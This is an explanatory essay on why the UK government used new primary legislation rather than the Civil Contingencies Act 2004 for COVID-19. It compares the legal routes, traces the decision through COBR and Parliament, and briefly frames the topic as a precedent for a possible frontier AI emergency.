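# Why the UK did not use the Civil Contingencies Act for COVID-19, and what this suggests for a frontier AI emergency

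## What emergency laws did the UK have when COVID-19 arrived?

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 (CCA) is the United Kingdom's general statute on civil emergencies. Part 1 requires local bodies such as the emergency services, councils and the NHS to plan for emergencies. Part 2 lets ministers make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, before Parliament has approved them. Ministers did not use Part 2 when COVID-19 reached the country in early 2020. Instead, they took a new statute, the Coronavirus Act 2020, through Parliament in March, and imposed lockdown in England by regulations under an older law on infectious disease, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 (the 1984 Act). If frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) caused an emergency, ministers would face a similar choice between the CCA, any narrower laws that applied, and a new Act.

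In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), the second report of the public Covid-19 Inquiry, Baroness Hallett listed three legal routes open to the government when the virus arrived: the Civil Contingencies Act (CCA), existing public health law, and new primary legislation. The routes differ in who makes the rules, when Parliament votes on them, and what a court can do about them.

### Acts, regulations and the courts

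Primary legislation means an Act of Parliament. A bill becomes an Act once the House of Commons and the House of Lords have passed it and the monarch has given royal assent. UK courts cannot strike down an Act. Secondary legislation is law that ministers make under a power that an Act gives them. It usually takes the form of regulations, in a document called a statutory instrument. Ministers can make regulations within hours, but they must stay within the limits of the Act that gave them the power.

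In a judicial review, a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its policy was wise. If ministers make regulations that the parent Act does not permit, or reach their decision irrationally or by an unfair process, the court can quash the regulations. The Human Rights Act 1998, which gives effect in domestic law to the European Convention on Human Rights, adds another ground of challenge. A court can normally quash regulations that breach a Convention right, but if an Act breaches one, the court can only declare the Act incompatible with the Convention, and it stays in force unless Parliament changes it.

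Parliament has several procedures for controlling regulations, and the parent Act determines which one applies. Under the draft affirmative procedure, ministers lay a draft before both Houses and cannot make the regulations until both have approved it. Under the made affirmative procedure, ministers make regulations that take effect at once but lapse unless Parliament approves them within a set time, which Hallett gives as 28 days for public health law. Lesser measures go through a negative procedure, under which regulations stand unless Parliament rejects them within 40 days. Members can ordinarily only approve or reject regulations as a whole, whereas they can amend a bill.

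Devolution is the transfer of power from the UK Parliament to elected legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, each of which has its own government. Public health has been devolved in all three since 1999. England has no legislature of its own, so UK ministers run health policy there. The UK Parliament can still legislate for all four nations, even on devolved subjects. A pandemic could therefore lead to one set of rules from London or four sets from four governments, depending largely on which statute is used.

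### Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act

Section 20 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* allows the monarch to make emergency regulations by Order in Council, a formal order made on ministers' advice at a meeting of the Privy Council. If arranging such an order would involve "serious delay", a "senior Minister of the Crown" can make the regulations instead. Senior ministers include the Prime Minister, every Secretary of State and the Commissioners of the Treasury, so a Health Secretary could have signed COVID-19 regulations personally.

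The Act defines "serious delay" as a delay that might "cause serious damage" or "seriously obstruct the prevention, control or mitigation of serious damage". Ministers therefore don't have to show that waiting would do harm, only that it could do so.

**What counts as an emergency.** Section 19 covers an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, or to the environment, in the United Kingdom or in one of its nations or regions. It also covers war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. For human welfare there is a closed list, and the event must involve or be capable of causing at least one of the things on it:

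- deaths
- illness or injury
- people losing their homes
- damage to property
- disruption to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel
- disruption to communication systems
- disruption to transport
- disruption to health services.

The event can happen abroad. A Secretary of State can add or remove kinds of disruption from the list by an order that both Houses of Parliament have approved in draft.

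A pandemic clearly fits this definition. In the Law Gazette's *Disdain of past legislation* (2020), Andrew Blick of King's College London and Clive Walker of the University of Leeds wrote that coronavirus fully met at least three of the listed items: loss of life, illness, and disruption of health services. They added that Parliament had expressly considered pandemic influenza when it debated the bill.

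The government's explanatory notes to the Act also name an epidemic as an example of an emergency. Hallett cites the example in her account of Part 2, but in the notes' *Commentary on Sections* it appears under section 1, which defines "emergency" for the planning duties in Part 1. The Part 1 definition covers an event that threatens serious damage in "a place in the United Kingdom", while Part 2 requires the threat to extend at least to a region. This difference did not matter in 2020 because the virus threatened the whole country.

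Whoever makes emergency regulations must be satisfied that three conditions in section 21, known together as the triple lock, are met. The first is that an emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur". The second is that it is necessary to make provision to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of the emergency. The third is that the need for that provision is urgent, a term Part 2 does not define.

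The necessity condition comes with more detail, because Parliament had to decide what should happen when another law already covers the ground. Subsection (5) deals with regulations that would simply repeat an existing law. Repeating it counts as necessary "if, in particular," one of the following is true:

- ministers cannot rely on the existing law "without the risk of serious delay"
- they cannot find out, again without that risk, whether they can rely on it
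- the existing law "might be insufficiently effective".

Subsection (6) applies the same tests where ministers could make the rule they want under a power in another Act. They may use the CCA instead if using the other power would risk serious delay, if they cannot find out in time whether it covers the rule, or if the rule "might be insufficiently effective if made under the existing legislation".

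A minister who wanted to close shops in England in March 2020 would have needed a reason to use the CCA instead of the 1984 Act, which was already in force: the 1984 Act was too slow, its scope was too doubtful to resolve in time, or it might not work well enough. The third reason is fairly easy to give because the Act only has to be possibly inadequate, and the words "in particular" allow reasons that the subsections do not list. Still, according to the official note on section 21, the subsections create a "presumption" against emergency regulations where existing legislation is adequate. Both subsections concern laws that already exist. Lawyers came to disagree on the separate question of whether the CCA is also ruled out when Parliament still has time to pass a new bill.

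Official guidance uses stronger language than Part 2 of the CCA, which does not contain the words "last resort". The Cabinet Office's crisis manual, *The Amber Book* (2025), calls emergency powers a "last resort option" and warns local planners not to count on them. The Scottish guidance site Ready Scotland describes a "last resort safety net" for cases where there is no time to legislate normally. The Institute for Government reported in *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* that the guidance reserved the CCA for the highest category of emergency, such as a Chernobyl-scale industrial accident.

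If the conditions hold, emergency regulations under section 22 can contain "provision of any kind that could be made by Act of Parliament". They can also do anything that ministers could do under the Royal Prerogative, the powers that the Crown holds without needing a statute. Section 22 specifically allows regulations to ban travel, gatherings or any other activity they specify, and to order people to leave a place or stay out of it. Regulations can also provide for the confiscation or destruction of property, with or without compensation, require a person or body to perform a function, and provide for the deployment of the armed forces.

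Regulations can also "disapply or modify an enactment". Constitutionally, this is the most striking power, because it lets ministers suspend or rewrite Acts of Parliament by statutory instrument. These powers would easily have covered a general stay-at-home order and most of the administrative changes a strained health service might need, such as relaxing the rules on who can practise medicine.

**What they cannot do.** Every provision must be appropriate for dealing with the emergency, and its effect must be "in due proportion" to the aspect of the emergency at which ministers aim it. The regulations have to open with a statement in which the maker specifies the nature of the emergency and declares that the triple lock, appropriateness, proportionality and compatibility with Convention rights are all satisfied. Section 23 then puts certain things out of reach altogether:

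- Regulations cannot compel military service.
- They cannot ban strikes or other industrial action.
- They cannot amend the Human Rights Act or Part 2 itself.
- They cannot alter procedure in criminal proceedings.
- They can create offences only for breaking the regulations, disobeying an order under them, or obstructing somebody who is carrying them out. Only the lower criminal courts can try these offences, and the maximum penalty is three months in prison or a level 5 fine, the top step on the standard scale of fines.

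The bar on changing criminal procedure had some relevance in 2020, when the government wanted more court hearings, including criminal ones, to take place by video link. Blick and Walker noticed the problem and thought a separate Act could have solved it.

Ministers must lay emergency regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days of laying. Even with approval, they last no more than 30 days from the date ministers made them. Ministers can then make fresh regulations, which are subject to the same time limits. There is no limit on the number of renewals.

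Section 28 applies when Parliament is away. If either House is not due back within five days of the regulations being made, it must meet within that period. The monarch recalls Parliament by proclamation if it has been prorogued, meaning that a session has formally ended, and the Speakers recall the two Houses if they have only adjourned.

Parliament can also cancel or amend emergency regulations at any time if both Houses pass resolutions to do so, a power it lacks over most secondary legislation. For example, if the Commons accepted the closure of shops but objected to the closure of churches, it could, with the Lords' agreement, remove the church closures and keep the rest.

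The CCA's emergency powers belong to the UK government. Before making regulations that extend to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, a senior minister must consult the Scottish Ministers, the Welsh Assembly (still named as such in the Act), or the First Minister and deputy First Minister of Northern Ireland, respectively, but does not need their consent. The minister can skip consultation if the matter is urgent, and a failure to consult does not invalidate the regulations. The regulations must also provide for a coordinator in each devolved nation and English region they cover, who must follow a senior minister's directions.

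Section 30 treats emergency regulations as secondary legislation for the purposes of the Human Rights Act, even when they amend an Act. A court can therefore annul them for breach of a Convention right, which Blick and Walker point out is a stronger remedy than the declaration of incompatibility available against an Act. A claimant could also argue that ministers had no proper basis for concluding that the triple lock was met. It is unclear how closely a judge would examine that, because no such case exists. The Institute for Government noted that no government had ever used the powers.

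*The Amber Book* sets out how officials would now make emergency regulations under the CCA. The department in charge of the emergency first establishes that neither existing powers nor ordinary legislation would be adequate in the time available. It then gets its minister's agreement and brings in Parliamentary Counsel, the government's legislative drafters. COBR, the committee of ministers and officials that manages crises, agrees the wording, and the King in Council makes the regulations. Officials then keep them under review. If an ordinary Act could later replace the regulations, *The Amber Book* calls for passing that Act and revoking them. The procedure therefore already allows emergency regulations to serve as a stopgap for a few weeks while Parliament examines a purpose-made bill.

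### Public health law in the four nations

The powers in the *Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984* that mattered in 2020 are newer than the Act's date suggests. They are in Part 2A, which Parliament added through the Health and Social Care Act 2008 and which was fully in force in England and Wales by July 2010. Part 2A is what the New Zealand Law Commission, in two reports that Blick and Walker discuss, called sectoral legislation, meaning emergency powers that lawmakers design in advance, at normal speed, for one kind of emergency. A sectoral law can be more precise than a general one, but it cannot be used outside its sector. Part 2A applies only to infection or contamination that "presents or could present significant harm to human health".

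Section 45B covers the border. It lets ministers make regulations on ships, aircraft, trains and the people in them, including for medical examination, detention and quarantine.

Under section 45C, the domestic power, ministers may make regulations to prevent, control or respond to the spread of infection in England and Wales. These regulations may restrict people, things or premises in response to a threat to public health. The restrictions named in the section include keeping children away from school, banning events or gatherings, and controlling the handling of dead bodies. Ministers may also use general regulations to impose many of the measures that magistrates can already order in individual cases. The term for each of these measures is a "special restriction or requirement". Magistrates can order an infected person to go into hospital, isolate, wear protective clothing, stop working,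 or accept limits on where they go and whom they meet. They can also close infected premises.

Section 45D allows regulations to restrict people only if ministers consider the restriction proportionate to its aim. It also distinguishes regulations that *impose* a restriction, so that it binds people directly, from regulations that *enable* one, so that a minister, a council or somebody else must first take a decision. Regulations can never directly impose a medical examination, removal to hospital, detention in hospital, or isolation or quarantine. They can give officials the power to order special restrictions only where there is "a serious and imminent threat to public health". The ban on direct imposition does not cover limits on a person's movements and contacts. The section does not mention an order for an entire population to stay at home, so it was unclear whether such an order counted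 as isolation or as a limit on movements and contacts, and the question later reached the courts.

Regulations under either the border or the domestic power also cannot require anyone to undergo medical treatment, including vaccination. Offences they create can be punished only by a fine, whereas the CCA permits up to three months in prison. They can amend other legislation only to give effect to an international agreement, so ministers could not have used Part 2A to rewrite, for example, employment law or the rules on registering doctors. Two further safeguards apply only to the domestic power. Anyone whom an official places under a special restriction must have a right of appeal to a magistrates' court, and if the restriction is detention or isolation, the regulations must provide for a review at least every 28 days.

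Both Houses must normally approve a draft of any domestic regulations that significantly affect people's rights before ministers can make them (the "draft affirmative" procedure). Section 45R lets ministers skip this step if they declare in the regulations that doing so is necessary "by reason of urgency". This test is much easier to meet than the triple lock, because ministers need not show that there would be serious delay or rule out other legislation. The regulations then lapse after 28 days unless both Houses have approved them, or on the day that either House votes them down.

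The 28 days do not run while Parliament is prorogued or dissolved, or while both Houses are away for more than four days. If ministers made regulations the day after Parliament rose for a four-week break, the restrictions could bind the public for about eight weeks before either House had to vote. Under the CCA, Parliament would have to be recalled within five days. Once Parliament has approved public health regulations, the 1984 Act sets no date on which they must end. Hallett notes that they last for as long as they specify, and that Parliament cannot amend them.

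These powers applied in England and Wales, where UK ministers held them for England and Welsh ministers for Wales. According to Hallett, Scotland's Public Health etc. (Scotland) Act 2008 contained an equivalent of the border power in section 45B. But Scotland gained a general counterpart to section 45C only with Schedule 19 of the *Coronavirus Act 2020*, at the end of March 2020. A Scottish Parliament note, *Comparison of the provisions in Part 1, Chapter 1*, sets the two texts side by side, and they match almost word for word.

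The Scottish schedule differed mainly in its penalties. Regulations made under it could carry up to 12 months in prison on summary conviction and two years on indictment, far more than the 1984 Act or the CCA allowed. The schedule had its own urgent procedure, with a 28-day limit that also paused for longer recesses. The schedule expired in September 2022.

Northern Ireland had the *Public Health Act (Northern Ireland) 1967*, which lacked such detailed powers until the Coronavirus Act added a temporary Part 1A on 25 March 2020. Part 1A was also close to a copy of the English law, with an urgent procedure and a ban on imprisonment, but it applied only to SARS-CoV-2. It expired in September 2023.

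Scottish ministers made *The Health Protection (Coronavirus) (Restrictions) (Scotland) Regulations 2020* under Schedule 19 to the Coronavirus Act on 26 March, one day after the Act became law. Two days later, Northern Ireland's Department of Health made *The Health Protection (Coronavirus, Restrictions) Regulations (Northern Ireland) 2020* under the 1967 Act. Using an urgent procedure, the department made the regulations at 9.15 pm, laid them before the Assembly at 10 pm and brought them into force at 11 pm, less than two hours after making them. Some accounts overlook these differences in legal basis. The Institute for Government, for instance, incorrectly places the regulations of all four nations under the 1984 Act.

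In February 2020, ministers could not have imposed a UK-wide lockdown under public health law without a new Act, because two of the four nations lacked the full domestic power. The CCA was the only statute then in force under which anyone could have ordered all four nations to stay at home.

### A new Act

Parliament can pass a law on any subject, so the government does not have to meet a legal test such as emergency, necessity or urgency to pass a new Act. It needs a majority in each House and enough time. A bill normally takes months to go through its stages, which include a debate on its principles at second reading, detailed work on the text in committee, a report stage and a third reading. When a bill is fast-tracked, the two Houses complete these stages in days. The Coronavirus Bill took three sitting days, by Hallett's count.

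An Act can do everything that emergency regulations can, and it can also change criminal procedure, set heavier penalties, and stay in force for years without renewal. Members can amend the bill before it takes effect, though they will not change much if they have only a day to examine hundreds of pages. Passing an Act also requires that Parliament can meet and that the country can wait for it to finish.

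The courts cannot quash an emergency Act. At most, they can issue a declaration of incompatibility. But emergency Acts tend to give ministers new powers to make regulations and give directions, and the use of those powers is open to judicial review, as the Institute for Government points out for both the Coronavirus Act and the 1984 Act.

The table compares the routes as they stood in early 2020. The column for public health law describes England and Wales.

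| | CCA, Part 2 | 1984 Act, Part 2A | New Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | Triple lock: an emergency that has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur; necessity; urgency. Measures must also be proportionate. | A threat to public health from infection or contamination that could cause significant harm. Domestic restrictions must be proportionate, and officials can receive power to order special restrictions only if the threat is serious and imminent. | None in law. The government needs a majority in both Houses. |
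| **Speed** | Hours. Regulations can take effect before any vote. | Hours under the made affirmative procedure. Under the draft affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve a draft first. | Usually months; days for a fast-tracked bill. |
| **Duration** | At most 30 days, after which ministers must make new regulations. | If made urgently, 28 days without approval, leaving out longer recesses. After approval, as long as the regulations provide. | As long as Parliament chooses. Most of the Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit. |
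| **Scrutiny** | Both Houses must approve within 7 days of laying. They can amend or cancel the regulations, and must return early if away. | For significant domestic restrictions, both Houses vote beforehand, or within 28 days in urgent cases. They cannot amend, and nothing requires a recall. | Both Houses debate and can amend the bill before it becomes law. Fast-tracking shortens the time for this. |
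| **Exposure to the courts** | Courts can quash regulations that breach Part 2 or Convention rights. | Courts can quash regulations that go beyond the 1984 Act or breach Convention rights. | Courts cannot strike the Act down, but can declare it incompatible with Convention rights. They can still review regulations and decisions under it. |

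## How did ministers come to choose a new Act, and what was in it?

Ministers ruled out the CCA on 2 March 2020, three weeks before they announced a lockdown. By then, officials had spent almost a month working on a bill, starting from a draft the government kept for an influenza pandemic.

### The draft flu bill

In October 2016 the government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day test of how the UK would respond to a severe influenza pandemic. One lesson, Hallett explains, was that ministers would need to change laws and regulations at short notice. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit then responsible for emergency planning, worked out the changes with other departments and put them into a draft Pandemic Flu Bill.

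Clara Swinson (2023), the DHSC director general responsible for the Coronavirus Act, told the Inquiry that this earlier work played a key part in leaving enough time to pass a bill in 2020. The case against using the CCA came to depend on there being time to legislate, and there was time partly because officials had done much of the thinking before the virus existed. Without a draft to start from, they might not have been able to get a bill passed in the same few weeks.

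### COBR in February

The government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, SAGE, first met about the new virus on 22 January 2020. On 5 February COBR decided to develop plans for "an emergency bill to support the UK's response", and two days later officials briefed Matt Hancock, the Health Secretary, on the flu draft.

The first COVID-19 law, a set of regulations for England under existing public health law, followed on 10 February. It allowed officials to screen people who arrived in the country with symptoms and to detain those who had the virus. Ministers were therefore already using public health law for immediate control while they prepared a separate bill for later. The CCA first appears in Hallett's chronology on 26 February.

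COBR discussed the bill again on 18 February. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *Novel Coronavirus Outbreak (M) (4)* (2020), Hancock introduced a "maximalist list" of possible provisions and stressed that the bill should cover all four nations. Others worried about "scope creep" and asked whether the bill should apply to any pandemic. Hancock wanted policy decisions soon so that drafting could begin, and told departments not to discuss the proposals with outsiders unless ministers agreed.

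Hallett notes that 10 Downing Street and the government's Parliamentary Business and Legislation Committee, rather than COBR, would decide whether to legislate at all. According to Hallett, ministers meant to legislate only in a "reasonable worst case scenario", the severe but plausible outbreak for which departments plan.

At the same meeting, the director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat estimated that the outbreak would peak about three months after sustained transmission began, and ministers assumed that they would not need new law before the end of March. Hallett accepts that some of the modelling at the time was consistent with this assumption, but she criticises it for underestimating how likely the government was to need legal restrictions well before the peak, to slow the exponential growth in infections. Officials continued to judge the bill's timetable against the expected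 peak.

By 26 February ministers were more worried. Hancock told COBR that, given events in Italy, the worst case looked close to becoming the ordinary planning assumption. The influenza plans assumed 800,000 excess deaths. The minutes of that meeting, the Cabinet Office's *COVID-19 (M) (5)* (2020), also record a reason for not using the CCA. On this view, the CCA's "basic principle" was that a government that foresees an emergency should "take forward other legislation", so a COVID-19 bill was the right choice.

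Hallett says COBR agreed on this. The minutes list it as one of several points made in discussion, without naming a speaker, and the formal decisions at the end cover only advice to schools and guidance on excess deaths. The minutes record no argument against it.

### The note of 27 February

The next day the Civil Contingencies Secretariat set out the legal position in a two-page note, *Covid-19 and the Civil Contingencies Act (2004)*, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since published. It is the fullest surviving explanation from the time.

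The government could use the CCA lawfully only if the outbreak met the triple lock, and the officials saw "a doubt" about urgency. They called COVID-19 a "rising tide" event, an emergency that builds over weeks or months and that people can see coming. A World Health Organization declaration of a pandemic, or advice from SAGE that the worst case was likely, would give about eight weeks' notice of the peak. If ministers introduced a bill in time, the peak would "arguably" not be urgent in the sense the CCA required. The officials also quoted the government's own guidance on the CCA, under which a bill that ministers could fast-track through Parliament "must be used in preference".

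The officials then considered what would happen if ministers used the CCA anyway and a court disagreed with them about urgency. The court could strike down the regulations and leave the government without its powers in the middle of an outbreak. Because Part 2 was untested, there was "real uncertainty" about how judges would approach it. The government would depend heavily on these powers, so the officials thought it inadvisable to take this risk when an Act would be less vulnerable to legal challenge.

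Another objection was that Parliament would have to give fresh approval every 30 days. SAGE expected the peak in 8 to 12 weeks, and the powers would be needed before then, so a vote could fall during the Easter recess or a later one and force a recall. Some measures would also have to last for months, so the government would probably need an Act eventually. It would then have taken on the legal risk and still had to prepare a bill.

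The officials also mentioned political drawbacks. Governments had always presented the CCA as a last resort, and its first use might look like "an overreaction or failure to prepare". Ministers had promised an independent review within a year of any use, which would examine whether they had considered the alternatives first.

Still, the officials kept the CCA in reserve for the "unlikely event" that the bill could not pass and no other route to the powers was viable. They said the main argument for a bill was that Parliament could scrutinise it beforehand. Hallett reads the note as cautious and points out that it contains no definitive legal assessment. Lawyers later disagreed about whether the officials had interpreted urgency correctly.

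### The decision of 2 March

Boris Johnson, the Prime Minister, chaired COBR on 2 March. Most of the Cabinet attended, and the leaders of the three devolved governments joined in person or remotely. According to the minutes, the Cabinet Office's *COVID-19 (M) (6)* (2020), Hancock said that getting royal assent for the bill by the end of the month was a priority. He added that the bill had a sunset clause, a provision that makes a law expire on a set date.

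Someone then asked whether ministers could use the CCA. According to a single bullet point in the minutes, the meeting agreed that the CCA "could not be used" instead of a bill, because there was "still time to legislate". Johnson summed up in favour of the bill, and COBR decided that the government should find parliamentary time for it in March.

Officials had written that the worst case "may not pass" the urgency test and that ministers could still turn to the CCA if the bill failed. Four days later, the minutes recorded a flat "could not" and did not mention the CCA as a fallback. Ministers who wanted a bill may have found it convenient to treat a legal risk as a legal bar, or a minute-taker may have compressed the discussion. The minutes are too short to show which. The Cabinet Office's briefing for Johnson had also recommended the bill, partly on political grounds.

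The devolved leaders seem to have thought the choice was the UK government's to make. Mark Drakeford, the First Minister of Wales, told the Inquiry he had a "very clear impression" of this, and Nicola Sturgeon, the First Minister of Scotland, said that the UK government made the decision. Drakeford also understood at the time that the bill would follow the basic scheme of the CCA, with the main decisions taken in London and carried out by the devolved governments.

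In *Covid-19*, a Cabinet Secretariat paper of 9 March, Hammond and Sweeney (2020) told ministers that the devolved governments would control the bill's powers in their own areas of responsibility. UK ministers could switch those powers on or off only with the consent of the devolved governments, which were happy to give it through a minuted decision at COBR.

The same paper explains how officials chose the Act's contents. They went back to the flu draft, asked departments whether measures they had discarded were still unnecessary, and asked what else this virus might require. Every department and devolved government had to confirm that a provision was necessary to prevent significant harm and could be made only through primary legislation. Officials dropped proposals that failed either test.

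The Bill kept a change to NHS pension rules. Some retired staff would have had their pensions suspended if they came back to work. Ministers could have changed the scheme's rules by ordinary regulations, but that would have required a public consultation, which the department could not finish by the week of 23 March. Another clause came from Yellowhammer, the planning for a no-deal Brexit. The environment department asked for a power, already drafted, to demand information from food companies that would not give it voluntarily.

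COBR agreed the bill's contents on 11 March. A slide for that meeting, later released as DHSC's *Covid-19 Bill COBR Decisions Required* (2025), schedules introduction for the week of 16 March and royal assent for 31 March, before the peak. Hallett found that another version of the plan had the bill starting on 24 March, and that the government brought this forward to allow "9 days in Parliament".

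### The bill in Parliament

The bill had its first reading in the Commons, a formality without debate, on Thursday 19 March. The Commons completed all the remaining stages on Monday 23 March and passed the bill without a vote. The Lords began considering it on Tuesday 24 March and finished the next day, when it received royal assent.

Parliament debated the bill on three days, but sources count its passage as three or four sitting days, depending on whether they include the first reading. Hallett counts three, one in the Commons and two in the Lords. *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government’s handling of Covid-19* (2020), a report by the Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, gives both figures, stating that royal assent came "three sitting days later" and that the bill took four days "including the date of First Reading".

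The haste caused some practical trouble. At the Commons committee stage, the chair warned members to check that they had the right version of the amendment paper (Hansard transcript, Parallel Parliament, 2020). Four government amendments on extradition were on a separate sheet because the office that handles bills had made a mistake.

MPs won one important change. The original bill gave ministers its powers for two years, with a debate in Parliament after the first. On 18 March, Jeremy Corbyn, the Labour leader, asked for a vote every six months. The Labour MP Chris Bryant wanted renewal every 30 days, as in the CCA. The Conservative former minister David Davis tabled an amendment to end the Act after one year and threatened a rebellion. On 23 March, the government gave way and amended the bill to require a Commons vote every six months, but kept the two-year limit.

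The review was a weaker check than it sounds. The Institute for Government's *Legislation to manage the coronavirus pandemic* explained that ministers had 21 days to end the powers if the Commons voted against renewal. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee said the motion was "all or nothing", correcting the Institute's view that MPs could reject some of the powers and keep others. An MP who objected to the detention powers, for example, could vote against them only by also voting against the emergency registration of nurses. In March 2021 the Commons renewed the powers by 484 votes to 76. The devolved legislatures had no equivalent vote.

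In *Parliament, the Pandemic, and Constitutional Principle in the United Kingdom*, Grez Hidalgo, de Londras and Lock (2022) studied the Westminster debates on the bill, the six-monthly reviews, and the debates on legislative consent motions in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A devolved legislature uses these motions to agree to a Westminster law on a devolved subject. They found parliamentary accountability "lacking in significant ways". In their view, the government took decisions that limited Parliament's capacity to scrutinise the powers, MPs failed to make the most of the reviews, and consent motions were a poor way for devolved legislatures to hold the UK government to account. They trace these problems to the mindset of the people involved, who did not give accountability enough weight, rather than to the emergency itself.

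Sir Stephen Laws, who once headed the government's legislative drafters, told the Commons committee that there is usually neither the time nor the "political room" to scrutinise emergency legislation properly, so Parliament settles for holding ministers to account afterwards.

The Whitehall records support Grez Hidalgo and colleagues on the question of time. COBR asked for a bill on 5 February, and Parliament first saw one six weeks later, on 19 March. Edward Argar, a health minister, told the committee that the drafting took about three and a half weeks of intense work, and Lord Bethell, who took the bill through the Lords as minister, conceded that it was "drafted on the hoof". Even so, COBR had settled the contents by 11 March. Ministers had chosen to consult only trusted organisations, in confidence, and could have shown a draft to a parliamentary committee at least a week earlier. Laws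 has a better case on political room, because by 23 March few MPs wanted to be seen holding up a bill to help the NHS.

It also seems a little harsh to blame MPs for the weak reviews. They could certainly have prepared better and argued harder, but the government had designed a vote in which they had to accept or reject everything, and they could hardly reject everything. In evidence to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Coronavirus Act—Two Years On* (2022), Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, questioned whether a 90-minute debate on a "take it or leave it" proposition was the kind of accountability members wanted. Ronan Cormacain of the Bingham Centre for the Rule of Law thought most sensible parliaments would accept everything if the only alternative was to reject everything.

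### What the Act did

Hammond and Sweeney had sorted the provisions into four groups: increasing the number of staff and using them flexibly, relaxing legal requirements on public bodies, slowing the virus, and managing the dead. By the time the bill became law, the government had added a fifth purpose, supporting people. Most of the Act was about keeping services running while many people were ill.

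**Health and care staff.** Officials were planning for a fifth of NHS staff to be off sick at any one time. The Act let regulators temporarily register retired doctors and nurses, medical students, paramedics, social workers and others. The government could cover them against clinical negligence claims if they had no other insurance, and the pension rules no longer penalised people for coming back.

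The new Act let councils set aside some duties under the Care Act, which governs adult social care. It also let doctors detain and treat people under mental health law without some of the usual safeguards, such as a second medical opinion, if there were not enough staff. The government never used the mental health provisions in England and removed them in December 2020.

Schedule 21 contained powers to detain and isolate people who might be infectious. Schedule 22 allowed ministers to restrict events and gatherings and to close premises, and Schedule 16 allowed them to close schools and childcare.

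**Courts and elections.** The Act allowed more court hearings to take place by video or telephone. It also postponed the May 2020 local elections by a year and let ministers postpone other polls. The changes to criminal courts were among the few that ministers could not have made under the CCA.

The Act changed the rules on sick pay and protected tenants from eviction. Its most expensive provision, section 76, was also one of its shortest. It allowed the Treasury to direct the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, to take on new functions in connection with the virus. This was the legal basis for the furlough scheme, through which the state paid most of the wages of people whose employers had no work for them. Jeff King, a law professor at University College London who had advised the Lords Constitution Committee on the bill, called section 76 "a very thin provision" and said the scheme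 ultimately funded 11 million jobs.

The Act filled the gap in the Scottish and Northern Ireland governments' public health powers. King and Cormacain considered this necessary. Cormacain, who drafted coronavirus regulations for Northern Ireland, said these powers were "clearly and definitely needed in order to protect life", whereas many of the Act's other powers were helpful ways of coping.

Most of the Act was due to expire after two years, on 25 March 2022. Ministers could end particular provisions earlier or extend them by up to six months. They could also suspend a provision and revive it later if there was another wave, but once a provision had expired, only a new Act could bring it back. The Health Secretary had to report to Parliament every two months on which powers were in force. The government ended some provisions early, in 2021, and extended five, including those on remote court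 hearings, until September 2022.

Ministers relied on the Coronavirus Act less than its size suggests. According to Fox, the government had laid 565 statutory instruments before Parliament in connection with the pandemic by January 2022, and had made only 27 of them under the Act. Three of those ended powers early, and the largest group, 11, dealt with business and residential tenancies. These figures understate the Act's importance because they leave out powers that ministers could use by giving a direction, including the one in section 76. But Cormacain still seems right that ministers relied mainly on the 1984 Act.

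### Why there was no lockdown power

The Act contained no new power to order the people of England to stay at home. Schedule 21 covered individuals who might be infectious. Schedule 22 covered events, gatherings and premises, so ministers could have used it to close a theatre, for example. Hallett calls the omission of a stay-at-home power notable, since Parliament was still considering the bill when Johnson announced the lockdown on 23 March.

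She does not explain it, but the records suggest a reason. Officials included in the bill only powers that existing law did not provide, and King told the committee that the Act was meant to supplement the 1984 Act. If the drafters thought that ministers could already confine the population under the 1984 Act, they would have seen no need for a lockdown clause for England. This explanation fits their treatment of Scotland and Northern Ireland, where the general power was missing and the drafters added it.

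Timing also mattered to what went into the bill. On 2 March the Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, warned COBR that measures to delay the virus should not be brought in too early. A week later Hammond and Sweeney described many of the bill's measures as tools for the "mitigate" phase, in which the government would manage the peak. COBR approved the bill's contents two days after that, when a nationwide order to stay at home was not yet the policy, and nobody in these papers asks for the power to make one.

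COBR discussed tighter social distancing on 20 March, the day after the bill was introduced. Cases were rising fast and the bill was not yet law, so officials recommended using the 1984 Act. The government could have added a lockdown clause on 23 March, when it amended the bill to include the six-monthly vote. That would have given Parliament a say on lockdown before it took legal effect and removed any doubt about whether ministers had the power. Instead, ministers imposed the lockdown in England by regulations under the 1984 Act on 26 March, the day after the Coronavirus Act became law.

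## Was the government's legal reason sound?

Ministers defended their decision in Parliament from March 2020 onwards, mostly on legal grounds. Set out in steps, the argument was:

1. Ministers can make emergency regulations only if the need for them is urgent.
2. A need is not urgent if Parliament can pass a bill in time to meet it.
3. The government saw the pandemic coming weeks ahead, so Parliament could pass a bill in time.
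4. Emergency regulations would therefore have failed the urgency condition, or at least might have.
5. A court could then have quashed them and left the government without powers in the middle of an outbreak.

Nobody disputes that the CCA requires urgency, or that courts can quash emergency regulations. The dispute is about the steps in between.

Jacob Rees-Mogg, the Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs on 19 March 2020 that the CCA "would not have worked", because the government had known about the problem too early for it to count as an emergency under the Act. In April Michael Gove, the Cabinet Office minister, told the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee that the CCA was for "an unexpected bolt from the blue", whereas the virus had been "a developing threat". Gove called this "the clear advice" and warned that somebody might go to court to challenge regulations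 made under the Act, because the government had foreseen some of what it would need. Katharine Hammond, the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, later gave the committee a different reason. She thought the spirit of the Act was that ministers should use it only as a last resort, and should take a bill through Parliament instead if they could.

Rees-Mogg and Gove argued that the Act does not cover an event the government saw coming, which is wrong. Hammond made a different argument, that ministers should not use the Act while Parliament has time to legislate. His argument is better, though the Act supports it less than ministers implied.

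### Does an emergency have to be unexpected?

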